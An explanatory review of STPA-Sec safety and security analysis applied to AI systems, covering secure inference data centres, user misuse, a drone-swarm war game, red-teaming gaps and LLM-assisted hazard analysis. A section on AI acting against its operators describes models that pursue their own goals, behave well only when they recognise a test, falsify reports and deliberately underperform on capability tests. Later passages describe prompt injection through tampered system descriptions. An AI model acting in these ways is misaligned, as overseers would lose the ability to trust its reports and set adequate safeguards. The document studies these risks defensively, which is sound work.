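| Should it use general-purpose equipment? | No, a custom design for one purpose |
| What may enter the building? | Only restricted physical inputs |
| Who works there? | As few people as possible |

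Comer and Young started with a generic design and the steps the centre must carry out, removed every step and feature it did not need, and then defined how each remaining controller must behave. They repeated this as they added detail. Removing a feature can be more secure than guarding it, because a removed command cannot go wrong. The decisions also support one another. The Natanz attack showed that intruders can reach industrial controllers through engineers' laptops or a USB stick, so a centre without a network still needs fixed software and limits on what people carry in.

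The slides present "2 days vs 2 months" as a benefit to executives of agreeing on strategy first. They don't identify the tasks or the method of measurement, so the figure is a claim by the method's users rather than a trial result. Comer and Young are more candid about the effort, reporting "significant STPA process off-roading" (large departures from the standard procedure), which required a facilitator. They also say that only subject experts could make the design more general without losing accuracy. A team with the handbook but without Young might therefore have reached different decisions or failed to reach any.

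RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a similar design for data centres built specifically for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The centres would have fixed software, limited connectivity, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and considers the necessary technology proven. RAND's summary of the report does not mention STPA or Young. The resemblance and Comer's position at RAND make a connection plausible but do not establish that the March analysis influenced the August design.

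The August centres are meant to meet Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024 for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. Level 5 security could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. Current practice is well below that. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a news article relaying *Financial Times* reporting, cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminal groups without state backing.

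### When the user means harm

A data centre can keep outsiders away from a model, but someone with a legitimate account may still use it to do harm. In the mail assistant example, an employee who wants to sell the contract can approve the buyer's address. The check that stopped the prompt injection and the message to the wrong Anna lets this message through, because any message the user approves counts as safe.

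No full STPA-Sec study of such misuse seems to have appeared, and the nearest published work concerns honest users. In *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, Harguess (2025) analysed a representative decision-support system. The unsafe control actions included AI output that bypasses validation, late feedback when time is short and interfaces that erode the operator's trust. Under the handbook's definitions, the last two are causes of unsafe control actions rather than examples of them. Harguess's remedies included human supervision, limits on the system and better feedback to the operator, all of which assume an operator who wants the right outcome. MITRE (2025) applied plain STPA to a fictional AI system that offers hypotheses to intelligence analysts, to improve how the US Department of Defense tests such systems.

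Two papers on loss of control, the concern that people may become unable to direct or stop AI systems, also leave out misuse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) excludes malevolent humans from its scope. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers have modelled the misuse of AI for hacking by splitting an attack into steps and estimating a probability for each. That approach can draw on decades of records of how hackers work.

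The concepts of STPA-Sec extend to misuse if the analyst moves up a level in the control structure. The user still controls the assistant, but a higher controller must also keep the user within limits. For the stolen contract, that controller is the employer, which could require a second person's approval before certain files leave the company. If the user sends fraudulent messages to strangers, the loss falls on people outside the company and the employer may be the culprit, so the provider must enforce the constraint.

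The provider can refuse a request, withdraw a function or suspend an account, and each of these commands can be unsafe. For example, the provider may fail to suspend a fraudster, suspend an honest user whose messages look similar, suspend the fraudster only after the messages have gone out, or restore the account too soon. The relevant process model is now the provider's view of the user's purpose. Feedback about that purpose is often poor, since a request for a persuasive payment reminder reads much the same from an accountant as from a fraudster.

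The provider has to enforce some constraints because nobody else can. Only the provider can compare activity across accounts, and a dishonest customer has a motive to switch off any safeguard the customer controls. But closer monitoring produces more logs, which hold confidential material that an intruder could copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot suspend the model's users, so its constraints have to take effect before release.

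### When the AI may act against its operators

The user and the outsider are both people, but loss-of-control research considers the possibility that the AI model itself works against those in charge. This makes the model harder to place in a control structure. A model that edits code or sends messages is a controller, but it is also a controlled process, because people train it, instruct it and can switch it off. Barrett and colleagues describe this dual role, and Carlucci and colleagues diagram it for an AI company that uses a coding agent internally. In their diagram, a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both the engineers and the agent change the company's code.

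People have always been both controllers and controlled processes in STAMP, as managers under a regulator are, and they can lie to their superiors, unlike the machines in Leveson's work. A centrifuge has no representation of its operator, whereas a capable model may have one and act on it. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the AI has its own goals and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. It may also behave well during testing because it recognises the test, or manipulate the information its operators receive. At Natanz, malware placed between the machines and their controllers replayed false readings, whereas in this scenario the controlled process itself would falsify the information it sends.

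If the model may be the adversary, then the adversary may already be inside the control structure, so the analyst has to treat the model's reports as possibly deceptive from the start, not only in the loss scenarios. A rule that the model enforces on itself, or that relies on its own account of what it did, cannot protect against an adversarial model. The separate program that checks the mail assistant's outgoing messages would still work, as long as the assistant cannot alter it.

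Barrett and colleagues analyse only the simplest arrangement, in which a human controls a system that contains an AI. They leave out AI controllers and groups of AI agents, and they do not compare their framework with one built on another method. Carlucci and colleagues include the agent as a controller, but they reconstruct a generic company from public documents. They say other analysts would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards, and that they have not confirmed that any of the hazards they found occur in practice.

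One of those hazards is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. This could happen suddenly if the company replaces a model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. The constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. To enforce it, the safety team has to know what the model can do, and it learns this mostly from tests. If a model deliberately underperformed on those tests, the team would have a false process model and would approve safeguards that are too weak.

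## Trials on AI systems with measured results

In March 2026, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described a war game in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. A blue team used STPA-Sec to protect a swarm of drones, while a red team used a modified form of the method to plan attacks on the swarm. Young and Leveson had expected this kind of test between attackers and defenders by spring 2014.

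### A war game over a drone swarm

The drones watch the perimeter of a military base, and one operator supervises all of them. The operator tells an AI agent what the patrol should achieve, and the agent sends mission commands to the drones through a server. A computer vision model examines the sensor data and reports what it detects, so the operator can get an alert about an intruder.

Blue worked from the design and followed the usual steps, favouring defences that would work against several attacks at once. Red did not have the design. It chose the losses it wanted to cause, then worked out what any system of this kind must do: plan the mission, turn the plan into actions, avoid obstacles, keep each drone stable and on its route, and recognise what is worth reporting. Blue's system did all five. Red then looked for unsafe control actions and for attacks that would work on many designs,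 and noted what it would need to find out before attacking. Keeping a design secret is evidently weak protection against an attacker who can infer the system's functions from its purpose.

The teams listed the same four losses in different orders:

| Loss | Place on Blue's list | Place on Red's list |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of equipment or property | 2 | 4 |
| Failure to defend the base | 3 | 2 |
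| Loss of sensitive information | 4 | 1 |

If the order reflects priorities, Blue's last priority would have been to protect what Red most wanted. The hazards also matched closely, which Walsh and colleagues expected because hazards don't depend on how a system is built. Blue missed one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. Missing a hazard that early can be serious because the analyst also misses everything that would have been derived from it. But an uncontrollable drone would often end up in a collision or in enemy hands, and Blue had listed both.

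Red devised 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to Blue's system, 11 were unanticipated by Blue, and 10 were at least partly successful. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec "enables blue teams to anticipate red team attacks", although it did so for 10 of the 21. The conditions should have helped, since Blue knew its own system and Red was searching with much the same method. An outsider's attacks would probably have been harder to anticipate.

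Young and Leveson could reply that the aim isn't to foresee attacks, because a well-enforced constraint also stops attacks that nobody has imagined. On that view, the relevant result is that 10 attacks had at least some success, which isn't reassuring either. The totals imply that at least one unanticipated attack failed, though it may have been the irrelevant one. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many of the anticipated attacks succeeded anyway, so readers can't separate failures to anticipate attacks from failures to defend against them.

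Success seems to have been judged on paper, by comparing Red's plan with Blue's defences. In one plan, intruders disguised themselves as the base's own forces. The attack failed because Blue had a tagging system to identify friendly forces. Another plan distracted a drone from the real threat, and it succeeded because Blue had no defence against that. A third used visual patterns to confuse the vision model. Blue had considered two countermeasures of uncertain strength, and the recorded outcome was "Practical red teaming required". Walsh and colleagues report no flight test or simulation, name no judge, and give no rule for what counted as partial success. Judging plans on paper is good enough for finding out which defences need a real test, which they list among the exercise's contributions, but it does not measure how secure the swarm would be.

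The biggest gap is that no team used threat modelling. A third group using STRIDE or MITRE ATLAS, with the same design and hours, could have shown whether anticipating 10 attacks is a good result or a poor one. A red team trained in another method would also have tested Blue more independently.

### Red teams that stop at the model

Walsh and colleagues gave the method to the attackers as well because their institute was dissatisfied with how generative AI is red teamed. The institute argues that these red teams attack the model instead of the system around it and don't connect what they find to real-world harm.

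*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) supports the first half of the complaint with a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system, analysing its vulnerabilities or breaking into its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. A real attacker will attack whichever part is weakest. An AI red team testing the mail assistant described earlier would try to fool the model with planted text, and might never notice that an intruder could copy the provider's logs.

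*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* makes much the same criticism and adds that flaws can emerge from the interaction of models, users and their surroundings. Some specialists disagree with merging the two kinds of team. They think AI differs enough from other software that adopting the habits of cybersecurity would give a young field the wrong structure. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't care whether a weakness is an "AI problem" or a "software problem". They also point out that many known weaknesses of AI models have no fix. Like STPA-Sec, though by different reasoning, they recommend designs that stay secure when the model is fooled.

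The war game is consistent with the claim that the method widens a red team's view. Of the 20 attacks that Walsh and colleagues list by name, only about five directly target the AI models. The others target things like batteries, radio links, satellite positioning and the operator's attention. But the red team knew the purpose of the exercise, and there was no second red team for comparison, so it is unclear whether the method or the people produced the variety.

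### The shortage of trained analysts

How well STPA works seems to depend a good deal on the people doing it. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government project that had spent several years applying plain STPA to an important information system. They scored the work against an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero, 10 showed partial compliance, one was mostly met and none was fully met. The other two did not apply. The engineers were talented and used the right vocabulary, but they had no formal training, no experienced facilitator and no plan for carrying out the analysis. Comer and Young also needed a facilitator for their data centre.

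Thomas and Young present the standard as protection against the verdict that "STPA doesn't work". This is somewhat risky, because if every disappointing project is found to have done the analysis badly, no project can count against the method. The auditors also knew the outcome before they scored the work, and both advise organisations on STPA. Even so, a score of zero on 57 items is hard to attribute to bias. The score also makes it more important that Walsh and colleagues don't report how much training or time either team in the war game had.

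STPA requires a lot of writing, even from trained analysts. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues calculate that analyzing a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In their tool, people define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure, GPT-4o drafts the rest, and an engineer removes the mistakes. They cite two earlier studies of such drafting in which at most about half of the output was correct.

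*Improving System Safety in Aviation* automates the first step of plain STPA. It uses a small Llama model, fine-tuned for the task, to extract losses and hazards from documents describing a planned aviation system, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 81%. Of the 134 documents used, 99 were AI-generated. Identifying losses and hazards seems the wrong step to automate, because stakeholders may never have written down which losses they consider unacceptable.

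### Known flaws in medical devices

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning, with a focus on false data. For example, an app that recommends insulin doses may receive readings from another company's glucose meter through the patient's phone. If someone alters the readings on the way, even a sound model will recommend a dangerous dose. The app's maker can't inspect the whole system in advance because patients and clinics assemble it themselves.

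The analyst gives the tool a control structure, a description of the device, and information about its machine learning method and common attacks. The tool first searches the device's documents for the technologies it uses, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system. It then looks up each technology in a public database of known software flaws, takes the ten most recent entries, and asks GPT-4o whether each flaw could let someone alter the data that reaches the model. For each flaw where GPT-4o answers yes, a language model writes an attack scenario in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

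Hallajiyan and colleagues tried the tool on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Device | What it does | Flaws the tool selected | Flaws people confirmed | Scenarios the judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 13 |
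| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos for fertility treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Reads pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 8 |

The technology search had 100% precision and found all 30 technologies that the documents mentioned. Manufacturers keep many others confidential, so an outside analyst would start from an incomplete list. In the next stage, the tool selected 57 of 165 database entries, and people confirmed 36 of those, for a precision of 63.2%.

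The researchers checked a random 22 of the 108 entries the tool rejected and found none that were relevant. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the 108 included a dozen relevant flaws, a sample of that size would miss all of them about one time in twenty. The search also covers only the ten newest entries for each technology, so it can miss older flaws in software that a clinic may still be running.

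The headline figure of 95.3% accuracy for attack scenarios is the average of the five devices' percentages, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. Pooling the scenarios gives 32 correct out of 36, or 89%. The tool also wrote scenarios only for flaws that people had already confirmed. Without that check, it would have written 57 scenarios, including 21 based on irrelevant flaws. If all 21 are counted as wrong, about 56% of the scenarios would be correct.

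No one tried the attacks on a device. Two other language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. They checked that the text was consistent with the device, the flaw and the aim of injecting false data. This is easier than establishing that an attack would work. People graded only five scenarios, to choose between GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3 as the writer. GPT-4o won with 96.2% of its steps correct, against 94.4% and 93.6% for the other two, a difference of very few steps. One of the five test cases paired Linux with a well-known flaw in Windows, which suggests the human checking was not very strict.

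The tool saves time, taking a little over three minutes on the slowest device, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. But Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend a human review. At their rate of two minutes per flaw, checking the 22 flaws the tool selected for IDx-DR would take 44 minutes, not counting the time to read the scenarios.

### Working up from a list of flaws

In principle, the tool follows Young and Leveson's order. The manufacturer is meant to identify the losses, hazards and control actions before using the tool, which then helps with the loss scenarios.

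In practice the search runs upwards from a piece of software to a known flaw, then to an attack and finally to a harmed patient. It uses no table of unsafe control actions, and it assumes one kind of harm, in which the model gives a wrong answer because someone changed its data. GPT-4o has instructions to reject flaws that only leak information or only stop something from working, so the search excludes theft of patient records. It also excludes attacks that keep the insulin recommendation from arriving, although those could harm the patient too.

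A database of known flaws also omits those that nobody has reported. An analyst working downwards from "the patient receives too much insulin" might put a hard limit on the dose in the pump, which would help no matter which meter, phone or network had been compromised. The tool's results point towards repairing or avoiding particular products. Manufacturers need to do that too, and a quick search they can repeat every month is useful because the list of flaws keeps changing. Although the search uses a control diagram, it is closer to ordinary vulnerability management than to the strategy Young and Leveson had in mind.

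### Misleading the analyst

A language model that carries out the analysis can itself be attacked. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied plain STPA to their own AI-assisted analysis tool and found, among other hazards, that a tampered system description could steer the result. For example, someone who could edit the description of a chemical plant might insert an instruction to treat a certain valve as safe, and the engineers would receive an analysis that looked complete but missed hazards involving that valve.

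Tetteh and colleagues' tool treats every description as untrusted and records a digital fingerprint of it to reveal later changes. The fingerprint does not protect against text that was malicious from the start. They also tested 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including injected instructions. Giving the model 21 rules for doing the analysis properly raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. Adding eight rules about running the tool, including one on resisting injection, brought no measurable improvement, which they attribute to the test's single-question format.

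The medical tool is exposed in the same way, because it passes text from device manuals and public flaw reports to a language model. It discards any technology whose name doesn't appear in the documents, which removes names the model has invented but not names that someone else has added to the documents.
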